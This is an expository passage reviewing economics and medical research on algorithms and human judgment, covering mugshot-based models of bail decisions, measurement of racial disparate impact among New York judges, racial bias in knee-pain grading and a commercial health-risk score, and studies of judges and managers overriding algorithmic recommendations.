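A decision tree can only use facts that somebody thought to record. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) used models that imitate judges to look for influences on their decisions that researchers had not considered. They collected arrest records and mugshots from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, for 2017 to 2020, and had about 51,000 cases after exclusions. They trained their models on 22,696 cases, used 9,604 for their main results, and set aside the other 19,009 until a journal had accepted the paper. The findings were similar in those cases.

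Judges detained 23.3% of defendants in the main test data. A model that used both the records and the mugshots predicted these decisions with an AUC of 0.780, while a model that used only the mugshots reached 0.625. Since random guessing gets 0.5, the mugshot-only model achieved about 45% of the combined model's improvement over chance. By another common measure, the share is 27%. When defendants were ranked by how likely the model thought detention was from their faces, the top quarter were detained 20.4 percentage points more often than the bottom quarter. The difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

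Known features such as sex, age, skin tone and apparent trustworthiness explained only 22% of the variation in the mugshot model's predictions. To find out what else the predictions depended on, the researchers trained a pair of neural networks on the mugshots. One produced artificial faces and the other learned to distinguish them from real ones, until the artificial faces looked realistic. The researchers then altered an artificial face in small steps to raise its predicted chance of detention while keeping it realistic. In one example, the chance rose from 13% to 41%.

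People recruited online looked at pairs of these altered faces, guessed which one the model predicted was more likely to lead to detention, and learned after each guess whether they were right. Their accuracy reached 67% after 30 pairs. People who guessed the judge's decision from real mugshots were right only 51.4% of the time, probably because real faces differ in many irrelevant ways. Nearly 40% of those who saw the altered pairs said the faces differed in how well-groomed they looked. The researchers then produced new pairs that differed as little as possible in grooming, and about 22% of the comments on these mentioned a wider or fuller face, which the researchers call "heavy-faced".

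Separate groups of people rated the real mugshots for both features. Judges detained the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the most heavy-faced quarter 7 points less often than the least heavy-faced quarter. These average differences are large, but the two features together explain only about 0.6% of the variation in individual decisions. When the researchers account for the other features that people rated, the result for heavy faces barely changes, while the result for grooming falls by about half and becomes statistically borderline.

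The researchers also asked 15 people who worked for a public defender's office or a legal aid society what influences judges. Apart from race, none of them mentioned appearance. After looking at real mugshots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. Their guesses about whom judges had detained were about as accurate as the model's, but seemed to draw on different information. The sample is small, but it suggests experienced people had not noticed these patterns.

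### Whether appearance signals risk or misleads judges

A judge could be right to respond to a defendant's face if it conveyed something about risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan estimated how closely the face would have to track risk to explain judges' decisions. When the mugshot model's prediction rises by 10 percentage points, actual detention rises by 7.0 points. When predicted rearrest risk rises by 10 points, detention rises by 6.1 points. If judges used the face only as a sign of risk, a 10-point rise in the mugshot prediction should come with a rise in rearrests of about 11.4 points (7.0/6.1 × 10). Among released defendants, rearrests actually rose by 6.1 points.

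Defendants whose faces judges treat as dangerous are rearrested more often, but the difference is only about half what would be needed to explain the judges' behaviour. For risk to explain all of it, the link between faces and rearrest would have to be nearly five times as strong among detained defendants, whose behaviour nobody could observe. The researchers tentatively conclude that judges are making a mistake. Their calculation assumes that judges react as strongly to risk they see in a face as to risk the model finds in the data. Police may also react to appearance when they decide whom to arrest, which would make some faces look riskier than they are.

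It is also unclear whether grooming or a heavy face affects judges or only correlates with something else that does. The patterns remained after the researchers accounted for drug arrests and for how poor or mentally unwell the defendants looked. In an experiment, they showed online participants pairs of invented defendants with randomly assigned criminal records and randomly altered faces. Participants were more likely to detain defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. These effects were about as large as raising a defendant's predicted risk by 4 and 6 percentiles, respectively. But the participants were not judges, and their decisions did not affect real defendants.

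Earlier research on outside influences gives some reason for caution. As evidence that irrelevant factors affect judges, Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study which reported that American immigration judges grant asylum less often on hot days. Another researcher later corrected errors in that study and enlarged its sample, which led to a dispute over the result (Roodman 2025, *Opinion on the replication debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*).

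Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest testing the effect of appearance on real decisions by changing how clearly judges can see defendants. In Chicago, where defendants appear by video while everyone else is in the courtroom, a court could vary the size of the screen.

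## Measuring racial bias in human decisions

Researchers can't change the race of a defendant in court, so they have to use records of real decisions to find out whether judges treat Black and white defendants differently. Arnold and colleagues used 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, in which 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants were released before trial. Among defendants who came before the same court at about the same time, the gap was 6.8 percentage points.

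### Two comparisons that mislead

The table shows how such a gap can arise without bias when the groups differ in risk. The hypothetical judge releases 80% of the people who would not commit misconduct and 40% of those who would, whatever their race.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would behave if released | 80 | 65 |
| Of these, released | 64 | 52 |
| Would commit misconduct if released | 20 | 35 |
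| Of these, released | 8 | 14 |
| Total released | 72 of 100 | 66 of 100 |
| Misconduct among those released | 11% | 21% |

The judge treats equally risky people alike, but two comparisons wrongly suggest that she is biased. Her release rate is 6 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants, which looks like bias against Black defendants. An auditor might instead compare misconduct rates among the people she released. If she held Black defendants to a stricter standard, she would release only the safest of them, so they should have a lower misconduct rate than the white defendants she released. Their rate is higher, which looks like bias against white defendants.

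Comparing the average misconduct rates of released defendants of each race is not a valid test for a double standard, because most of the people a judge releases are not close calls. The averages depend mainly on how many very safe people each group contains. To detect a double standard, an auditor has to compare the borderline cases, meaning the riskiest people of each race whom the judge still released.

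Comparing defendants with similar files can also mismeasure bias, because files omit some of what determines risk and include facts through which discrimination can operate. Suppose a judge is harsher on possession of crack than of powder cocaine, although the two charges predict misconduct equally well, and more Black defendants face the crack charge. An auditor who compares only people with the same charge will miss the effect of this harsher treatment. When Arnold and colleagues adjusted for criminal history, charge, age and sex, the New York gap fell from 6.8 to 5.2 points, but the smaller figure is not necessarily more accurate.

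### Three meanings of discrimination

Economists call a decision racially biased when it comes from prejudice or a false stereotype. A prejudiced judge accepts less risk from Black defendants than from white ones. A judge who believes a false stereotype may intend to apply the same standard to everyone, but she overestimates the risk that Black defendants pose. The two causes are hard to tell apart in the data.

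A judge can engage in statistical discrimination without animosity or false beliefs. If two defendants look the same to her except for race, and she knows that 35% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants would commit misconduct, she may rate the Black defendant as riskier. Her estimates are right on average, but among defendants who would not commit misconduct, she is then more likely to jail those who are Black. American law forbids bail judges to use race in this way even when the averages are accurate.

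Disparate impact is the unequal treatment of equally risky people, whatever its source, including prejudice, stereotypes, statistical discrimination and neutral-looking habits such as the one about crack. The term comes from American law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, because the rule shut out many Black employees and had little to do with how well people did the job. The company's motive did not matter. Arnold and colleagues think that winning such a case would probably require a finding of disparate impact in their statistical sense, but that this might not be enough.

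### A judge who releases everyone

To compare equally risky people, an auditor needs to know how many defendants of each race would commit misconduct if released. The records of a judge who released everybody would contain this information. No such judge exists, so Arnold and colleagues estimated what those records would contain from the trend across real judges, who see similar defendants because cases are assigned by rota. The invented figures below show how this works.

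| Judge | White defendants released | Misconduct among them | Black defendants released | Misconduct among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Middle | 80% | 15% | 60% | 25% |
| Lenient | 92% | 18% | 80% | 30% |
| Releases everyone (extrapolated) | 100% | 20% | 100% | 35% |

More lenient judges release riskier people, so misconduct rises with the release rate, here by 1 percentage point for every 4-point increase. If the trend continues to a release rate of 100%, the average risk is 20% for white defendants and 35% for Black defendants.

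These two averages are enough to assess any of the judges. Suppose the middle judge saw 100 defendants of each race. She released 80 white defendants, of whom 12 committed misconduct and 68 behaved. Since 20 of the 100 white defendants would have committed misconduct if released, she released 12 of those 20 (60%) and 68 of the other 80 (85%). By the same reasoning, she released 15 of the 35 Black defendants who would have committed misconduct (43%) and 45 of the 65 who would have behaved (69%).

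Arnold and colleagues combine the two gaps into one number:

disparate impact = (1 − *m*) · *d*₀ + *m* · *d*₁

Here *m* is the average risk of all defendants, *d*₀ is the gap in release rates among people who would behave, and *d*₁ is the gap among people who would not. For the middle judge, *m* is 27.5%, *d*₀ is about 16 points and *d*₁ is about 17, so her disparate impact is about 16 points. The other 4 points of her 20-point raw gap reflect the difference in risk between the groups.

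The method assumes that the auditor is measuring the outcome judges are supposed to prevent, and that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judges. It doesn't require a predictive model, a theory of how judges decide, or the assumption that a strict judge would jail everyone a lenient one would.

### Two thirds of the New York gap

Several of the 268 judges in the New York data released a very high share of defendants, so the extrapolation is short. Arnold and colleagues extended the trend in three ways.

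| Method of extending the trend | Average risk, white defendants | Average risk, Black defendants | Disparate impact | Judges who favour white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points | 93% |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points | 93% |
| Local line, fitted mainly to the most lenient judges | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points | 87% |

They prefer the last row because it is the most cautious. It implies that 62% of the 6.8-point gap is disparate impact, and that 87% of judges release white defendants at a higher rate than equally risky Black defendants. To close the gap, judges would have had to release about 2,600 more Black defendants a year, or jail that many more white defendants.

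To test how far these results depend on the extrapolation, Arnold and colleagues also calculated a range from judges who release 90% of defendants, assuming that either all or none of the remaining 10% would commit misconduct. Disparate impact then ranged from 3.5 to 7.3 points. Given the cautious estimate of white defendants' risk, it would be zero only if Black defendants' average risk were 51.6%, which would make the racial difference in risk nearly twice as large as estimated. There is therefore good evidence of disparate impact in these courts, though its exact size is uncertain.

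In one check, they compared non-Hispanic white defendants with Black and Hispanic defendants together and estimated a disparate impact of 11.2 points, larger than the raw gap of 8.4. By their own formulas, this would mean that judges were on the whole more likely to release people who would commit misconduct than people who would not. More likely, the extrapolation was inaccurate for these groups.

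Judges' behaviour was fairly stable, since a judge's disparate impact in the first half of her cases helped predict it in the second half. Disparate impact was higher in Manhattan and Queens than in Brooklyn and the Bronx, and lower among newly appointed judges. Raw gaps in release rates exaggerated disparate impact but were a good guide to which judges had the most, so a court could use them to decide whose decisions to review. However, in a simulation that forced every judge to release both races at equal rates, white defendants became slightly less likely to be released than equally risky Black defendants.

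### Prejudice or group averages

To separate the sources of disparate impact, Arnold and colleagues had to add a model of how judges form and act on their impressions, similar to the one Chan and colleagues used for radiologists. They estimate that among defendants who were borderline cases for release, white defendants had a 65% chance of misconduct if released, compared with 58% for Black defendants. Judges were apparently willing to take bigger risks on white defendants, which is evidence of prejudice or false stereotypes, although the difference is only borderline statistically significant.

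In the model, judges also appear to discriminate statistically, which affects Black defendants in two opposite ways. Black defendants' higher average risk makes judges more likely to jail them. But judges also seem to have less precise information about Black defendants, which helps those defendants. A judge who can't assess a defendant's risk well falls back on the average, which is low enough for release. When the researchers simulated judges who applied the same standard to both races and had equally good information about them, between 3.9 and 6.2 points of disparate impact remained, compared with 4.7 in the model's baseline. Removing prejudice would therefore not guarantee equal treatment of equally risky people.

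This helps explain why Rambachan could show prediction mistakes for only about 20% of the judges he tested in the same courts. His test allows a judge to apply a different threshold to each race, and it doesn't count relying on accurate group averages as a prediction mistake. Judges who do either can pass the test and still have a large disparate impact.

Equal treatment by this measure would not make the whole system fair. The difference in average risk may result from how police patrol Black neighbourhoods, or from discrimination in housing and jobs. The estimates measure only the bias that judges add to these conditions.

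### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

In medicine, a grading scale can introduce bias even when doctors apply it correctly. Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than white patients whose X-rays radiologists grade as equally severe. The standard grade, which runs from 0 to 4, was developed decades ago in white British populations, so it may miss physical causes of pain in other patients. Researchers had often attributed the extra pain to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

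A team that included Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays. The data came from 4,172 Americans who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. The team tested the model on 1,295 patients held out from training. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Among patients with the same radiologists' grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it. Among patients with the same predicted pain score, the gap was 6.1 points, so the model's predictions accounted for 43%.

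| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Share the radiologists' grade accounts for | Share the model accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
| Income below $50,000 and above | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
| No college degree and degree | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

The X-rays therefore seem to contain signs of pain that the grade leaves out and that are more common among Black patients. The model may instead have recognised race from the X-ray and predicted more pain for Black patients on that basis. It still predicted pain among patients of the same race, so it must have used more than race, but it may have relied partly on race.

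A second experiment gives better evidence because the team retrained the model without any Black patients, so it could not have learned to treat signs of race as signs of pain. The model still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grade did. Models trained on equally large but diverse groups accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much as the grade. The team plausibly attributes this difference to the diversity of the training data, but 2.3 is the safer estimate.

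More than half of the racial gap remains unexplained, and the team could not tell which features of the knee the model uses. The model also predicts individual patients' pain poorly, explaining 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the grade.

The grade matters because patients with worse grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. If surgery required both severe pain and a severe grade, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify. If the model's score replaced the grade, with the same total number of knees classed as severe, 22% would qualify. These figures are simulated, because the team did not observe how surgeons decide.

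The result depended on the outcome the team chose to predict. If they had trained the model to reproduce the radiologists' grades, it would have learned the same omissions, and an audit based on it would not have revealed them.

### When the auditor is biased

A model can also introduce its own bias. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that American health systems use to find patients who need extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. The study used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital.

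The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The algorithm does not use race. Its developers trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost, assuming that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they face more obstacles to getting care. An accurate cost forecast therefore underestimates how ill they are. An auditor who checked the forecasts only against actual costs would have found almost no racial difference.

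In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure shows the size of the problem, but no algorithm could be expected to reach it, because the simulation uses patients' actual illnesses rather than a forecast. When the researchers trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, 14.1% of the highest-risk patients were Black if the algorithm predicted cost, and 26.7% if it predicted chronic conditions.

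Doctors did little to correct the score. The hospital showed them information about every patient in roughly the top half of scores and asked them to consider each one for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from those with the same scores, and this difference could be due to chance. The share would have been 26.9% if the hospital had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so doctors may not be responsible for all of the shortfall.

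Arrests are a similarly flawed measure of crime. Suppose 30 of every 100 people from each of two neighbourhoods would commit a crime if released, but police catch half of the offenders in one and a third in the other. The data will show 15 rearrests per 100 people in the first and 10 in the second, so a model will rate people from the first as 50% riskier. A judge who releases equal shares of both groups will then seem to favour the more heavily policed one.

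If police are more likely to arrest Black people who commit crimes, an audit based on rearrests overestimates Black defendants' risk and underestimates discrimination against them. Arnold and colleagues therefore suggest that their main estimate, which counts both missed court dates and rearrests, may be too low. They found a disparate impact of 5.1 points when they counted only missed court dates, so the finding does not depend on rearrests. Their main method also does not use prior arrests, unlike models that predict risk from a defendant's record.

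*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) applies the same method to an algorithm trained on New York bail data without using defendants' race. The algorithm recommended release for white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than for equally risky Black defendants, equal to about 77% of the raw gap in its recommendations. The same researchers had estimated a smaller disparity, 4.2 to 5.4 points, for the judges. An algorithm can have a larger disparate impact than judges even if it ranks defendants by risk more accurately.

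### Whether an algorithm's bias is easier to find and fix

Some economists and legal scholars argue that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. People can discriminate without knowing it, and their explanations may not be the real reasons for their decisions. An auditor can run an algorithm on the same case again with only the defendant's race changed, and repeat this thousands of times, which is impossible with a judge. The auditor can also examine the data the algorithm was trained on and the outcome it was built to predict.

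The health score supports this argument. After Obermeyer and colleagues traced the bias to the use of cost, the manufacturer confirmed the result in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the researchers and the company tried predicting a combination of health and cost instead, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They did not need a new statistical technique or more data about patients' race. A training course probably could not change thousands of doctors' judgments that much.

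Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used New York's rota to measure and remove differences in bail algorithms' predictions for equally risky Black and white defendants. The new algorithms were also more accurate, because the method corrects for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. Arnold and colleagues could only simulate a remedy for human judges. In the simulation, setting race-specific release quotas for the fifth of judges with the largest estimated disparities reduced average disparate impact by 36%. They leave open whether such quotas would be legal.

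The main reply is that outsiders rarely get the access they need to audit an algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues note that most algorithms in large-scale use are proprietary, and that their study was unusual because they had the inputs, the predictions, the outcome the algorithm was trained on and the patients' later health. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the study did not name the product or its developer, and that eight large insurers and two major hospitals declined to comment. Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* identifies the maker as Optum, which called the conclusions "misleading", saying that health systems use much more than cost to choose patients. At the hospital in the study, however, the racial mix of patients chosen with additional information and doctors' judgment was close to what the score alone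 would have produced.

Access is also not enough if the auditor checks the wrong thing. The health score looked fair when judged by cost, and competing algorithms were commonly evaluated the same way. The same error affected every hospital that used the product until somebody compared the scores with patients' health. Doctors' errors differ more from one another, so a patient misjudged by one doctor may get a better judgment from another.

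People are also easier to audit than the argument implies. Arnold and colleagues measured the disparate impact of 268 judges using only court records and the rota, without the judges' cooperation. They could not change one fact in a case and observe the same judge's new decision. Anyone who can run an algorithm can easily do that test on it, but a company that keeps its product closed can prevent outsiders from running the test or making the correction.

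## What happens when people overrule algorithms at work

The New York judges never saw the researchers' predictions. Where an algorithm already advises judges or managers, researchers can test more directly how well the human final check works by studying overrides, the decisions where a person departs from the algorithm's recommendation.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied overrides in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where bail judges have seen risk scores since the mid-2000s. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age and prior arrests, and gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends jail for defendants with the highest rearrest score, about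 16% of cases, and release for the rest, often with regular check-ins.

Judges paid some attention to these recommendations. Their release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changes from release to jail. But they overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to jail.

### Judge and algorithm at the same release rate

A judge may override the algorithm because she thinks its estimate of a defendant's risk is wrong, or because she wants to release more or fewer people than its designers did. Only overrides made for the first reason test how well she predicts risk.

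Suppose, with invented numbers, that the algorithm rates 60 of 100 defendants as low-risk, 20 as medium-risk and 20 as high-risk. If all 100 were released, 6 of the low-risk group, 4 of the medium-risk group and 8 of the high-risk group would commit misconduct. The algorithm recommends releasing the low- and medium-risk groups, which would lead to 10 cases of misconduct among 80 people, or 12.5%. Two judges see similar defendants and make their own release decisions.

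| | Released | Misconduct among them | Algorithm at its own cutoff | Algorithm at the judge's release rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 60 | 7 (11.7%) | 12.5% | 6 of 60 (10.0%) |
| Lenient judge | 90 | 12 (13.3%) | 12.5% | 14 of 90 (15.6%) |

The strict judge seems to beat the algorithm only because she releases fewer people. If the algorithm also released just 60, it would choose the low-risk group and do better than she did. The lenient judge is more accurate than the algorithm, though she seems to do worse because she releases more people. To release 90 as she does, the algorithm would have to add 10 people from the high-risk group, about 4 of whom would commit misconduct.

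Angelova and colleagues therefore measure the effect of a judge's discretion as

*Δ* = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm at the judge's release rate)

where *M* is the misconduct rate among released defendants. The strict judge's *Δ* is 1.7 percentage points and the lenient judge's is −2.2. A judge who accepts the algorithm's ranking and only moves the cutoff has a *Δ* of zero.

As a benchmark, if the court in the example chose people to release at random, about 18% of them would commit misconduct, however many it released.

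To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, the researchers extrapolated across judges, as Arnold and colleagues did in New York. They repeated the estimate for the defendants below each score cutoff. The lower scores required little extrapolation because at least one judge usually released everyone in that range.

### A poor average and a skilled minority

Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, figures that Angelova and colleagues kept in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than chance, meaning they could have reduced misconduct by choosing at random whom to release.

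The comparison with chance is the most surprising result and the least certain. It depends on the estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if everyone were released, compared with 15.9% of those judges released. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people they jailed would have committed misconduct. Another way of extrapolating puts the rate for all defendants at 13.5%, which implies a rate below 2% for those jailed. It is hard to believe that the people judges jailed posed so little risk. The margin of error is wide enough that jailed defendants may have been riskier than released ones, and the share of judges who did no better than chance could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%.

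The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is firmer. At least 87% of judges still did worse when the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge at each score and assumed the best or worst about everyone else. A more sophisticated algorithm, built like the one in the New York study, reduced misconduct by a further 0.4 points on average and did better than 95% of the judges.

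Judges did 2.4 points worse than the algorithm on average, but they differed a great deal, and the differences lasted. If a judge did 1 point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases, the researchers would expect her to do about 0.7 points worse in the second half. A ban on overrides would therefore stop many harmful overrides but also some useful ones, and it might not reduce misconduct in every courtroom.

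The evidence that the best judges beat the algorithm is weaker than the evidence that judges differ. The estimate that 10% of judges do so has a margin of error from about zero to 22%. The main method of correcting for luck also assumes that judges' true abilities follow a bell curve, which always has some people in its upper tail. A method without this assumption put the share at 8%, so the estimate does not depend much on it. The results for individual judges are too noisy to identify the skilled minority reliably, so a court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm could not use these data to pick them.

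### What the better judges did differently

To learn what skill consists of, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups, counting a judge as high-skill if the estimated probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This standard is generous, so some high-skill judges may well be worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct was 1.5 points lower than under the algorithm for the high-skill group and 3.5 points higher for the others.

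The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar files. The researchers also built a "predicted judge" to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two predicted judges performed almost identically, but the high-skill judges did better than theirs and the other judges did worse. The high-skill judges departed from their predicted judge mostly because of knowledge it lacked, while the other judges' departures were mostly noise. Some of this contrast follows automatically from sorting the judges by their results, since a judge who was merely lucky would also beat her predicted judge.

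Other evidence concerns the judges' decisions rather than their results, so it is less affected by luck in how defendants behaved. Judges in this city usually decide from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasts less than five minutes. The report includes private information, meaning information the algorithm doesn't use, such as the defendant's address and details of the charge. The researchers had copies of the reports, so they could examine much of what the judges knew.

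Low-skill judges were less likely than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a particularly good predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, although these did predict misconduct. At the same risk score, low-skill judges also required money bail 9.9 percentage points more often. To set a useful amount, a judge has to guess what the defendant can afford, because the report doesn't include that information.

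The high-skill judges were 12.8 percentage points more likely to order supervision as a condition of release and 9.3 points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions. The researchers interpret this as good use of private information about what defendants need. But if treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, these judges may be better at managing the people they release without being better at predicting who is dangerous. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

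The researchers also looked at how judges reacted after hearing a case in which the defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case had no bearing on the next defendants. Over the following four shifts, low-skill judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rates barely changed. The difference between the groups is only borderline statistically significant. Among all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. The additional detentions did not noticeably reduce misconduct among those released, and release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

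Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the high-skill group. The researchers suggest that police work may train people to decide quickly without considering alternatives. Experience, sex, race, political party, a law degree and work as a prosecutor had no clear relation to skill. The researchers tested eight characteristics, so one could easily have passed the usual statistical threshold by chance. The police result therefore needs to be confirmed elsewhere.

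Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey about how they decide whether to require money bail. High-skill judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, and less to race. The answers fit the court records, but the sample is small.

### Whether the judges had other aims

Apart from the extrapolation, the results hold only if cases reach judges at random within each shift and the researchers measure what judges are trying to achieve. This city's bail law makes the second condition more plausible because it lets judges consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, but judges may still have other aims.

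A judge who cares much more about violence than about missed hearings might do badly on a measure that counts both equally, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only missed court dates, only new arrests and only violent arrests. They found a similar pattern each time. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

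A willingness to accept more misconduct for the sake of racial equality doesn't explain why some judges did worse than the algorithm. About a third of judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm, among defendants who posed equal risk. But the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer than it.

### Overrides outside the courts

An employer can ask the same question about managers who overrule a hiring test. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that hire for one kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. Applicants answer an online questionnaire about their skills and personality, and an algorithm rates them green, yellow or red. Managers see the rating but can hire whom they like.

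The main measure of success was how long a worker stayed, because staff turnover is expensive in these jobs. The median worker left after 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training. Among workers who had already left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so Hoffman and colleagues could also compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed substantially longer.

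The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while turning down an applicant with a better colour rating on the test. In data on 91,000 hires by 445 managers, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when the researchers accounted for the test scores of everyone who applied. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers.

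Applicants were not assigned at random in this design, so other explanations are harder to rule out. The data do not record job offers, so a manager who hires a yellow applicant after every green one declines an offer appears to have overruled the test, even though she followed it. A manager may also make exceptions because that month's green applicants were unusually weak in ways the test couldn't detect. Hoffman and colleagues used several further analyses to limit these problems. They also checked whether managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster, and found no sign of this in the firms that recorded output per hour.

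In the bail study, by contrast, the judges who overrode the algorithm most often were not clearly better or worse than the others. An employer or court that only counts overrides may therefore learn little about how good those overrides are. The hiring result is also a tendency across managers, so some managers could still make many exceptions and be right about them.

Overrides can be useful across a whole workplace. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) studied staff who use a risk score to decide which calls to a child maltreatment hotline deserve an investigation. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score misstated the risk, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Human checks are meant to catch such errors. Staff decisions had substantially smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities than the algorithm alone would have produced, though this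 does not show that staff were more accurate overall. Disparities did not change from the period before staff had the algorithm.

### Young offenders in Virginia

Every judge in the mid-Atlantic city saw the algorithm's advice, so the data can't show whether the advice improved their decisions. A randomised trial, such as the one in Wisconsin, is the most direct way to find out. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) instead used a change in sentencing policy in Virginia. From July 2002, the state gave judges a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who had no record of violence and faced jail or prison under its guidelines. The state recommended an alternative punishment for roughly the quarter at lowest risk.

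The score influenced judges. In a 2019 draft, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just above and below the cutoff, who had almost the same risk but different recommendations. Those who barely qualified for an alternative punishment were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, judges gave an alternative punishment to fewer than half of the people recommended for one.

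The researchers measured the overall effect by comparing the change in outcomes for eligible offenders with the change for people whose cases did not qualify for a score. The rates of imprisonment and of new felony convictions within three years each changed by about 1 percentage point or less, and neither change was clearly different from zero. Judges had shifted punishment from people with low scores to people with high scores, with no detectable benefit to public safety.

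Part of the reason is that judges overrode the score in a consistent direction. Stevenson and Doleac found that young offenders received sentences about 23% shorter than older offenders with the same risk score and recommended sentence before the same judge. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. The judges may have known that a 20-year-old was likely to offend again and still thought prison was the wrong punishment. The law allows this view, so these overrides are not necessarily mistakes. No such defence applies to the disparity by race in the same comparison, where Black offenders received sentences about 13% longer than others.

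The score was also too weak to help much. Its AUC was 0.579, and the researchers' more elaborate model reached only 0.591. People convicted of similar non-violent offences are hard to tell apart by risk. Virginia is therefore a poor test of whether judges waste good predictions.

The researchers simulated a policy in which judges always followed the recommendations, and concluded that it would have reduced imprisonment but increased sentences for young offenders. In the 2019 draft, young offenders' chance of imprisonment rose by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders' in the simulation, compared with 4 points under the actual policy. The reduction in imprisonment depends on what the simulation assumes about the people it diverts from imprisonment and those it doesn't. Across four alternative versions, the change in imprisonment ranged from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of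 about 5.

Stevenson and Doleac suspect that bail judges are also reluctant to jail the young, and that researchers in studies such as the one in New York have mistaken this for poor prediction. The reluctance could explain some of the apparent errors, but probably not most. Angelova and colleagues also compared judges with the algorithm within groups defined by defendants' age, race, education and severity of charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Rambachan's test in New York allowed judges to treat younger defendants more leniently, and some judges still failed it.

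### Recommendations that protect the judge

An algorithm can give a judge both a prediction of risk and a recommendation about what to do. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effects of the two using bail decisions in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013. Judges there already had access to a rating of each defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants rated low or moderate risk, but did not change how the ratings were calculated.

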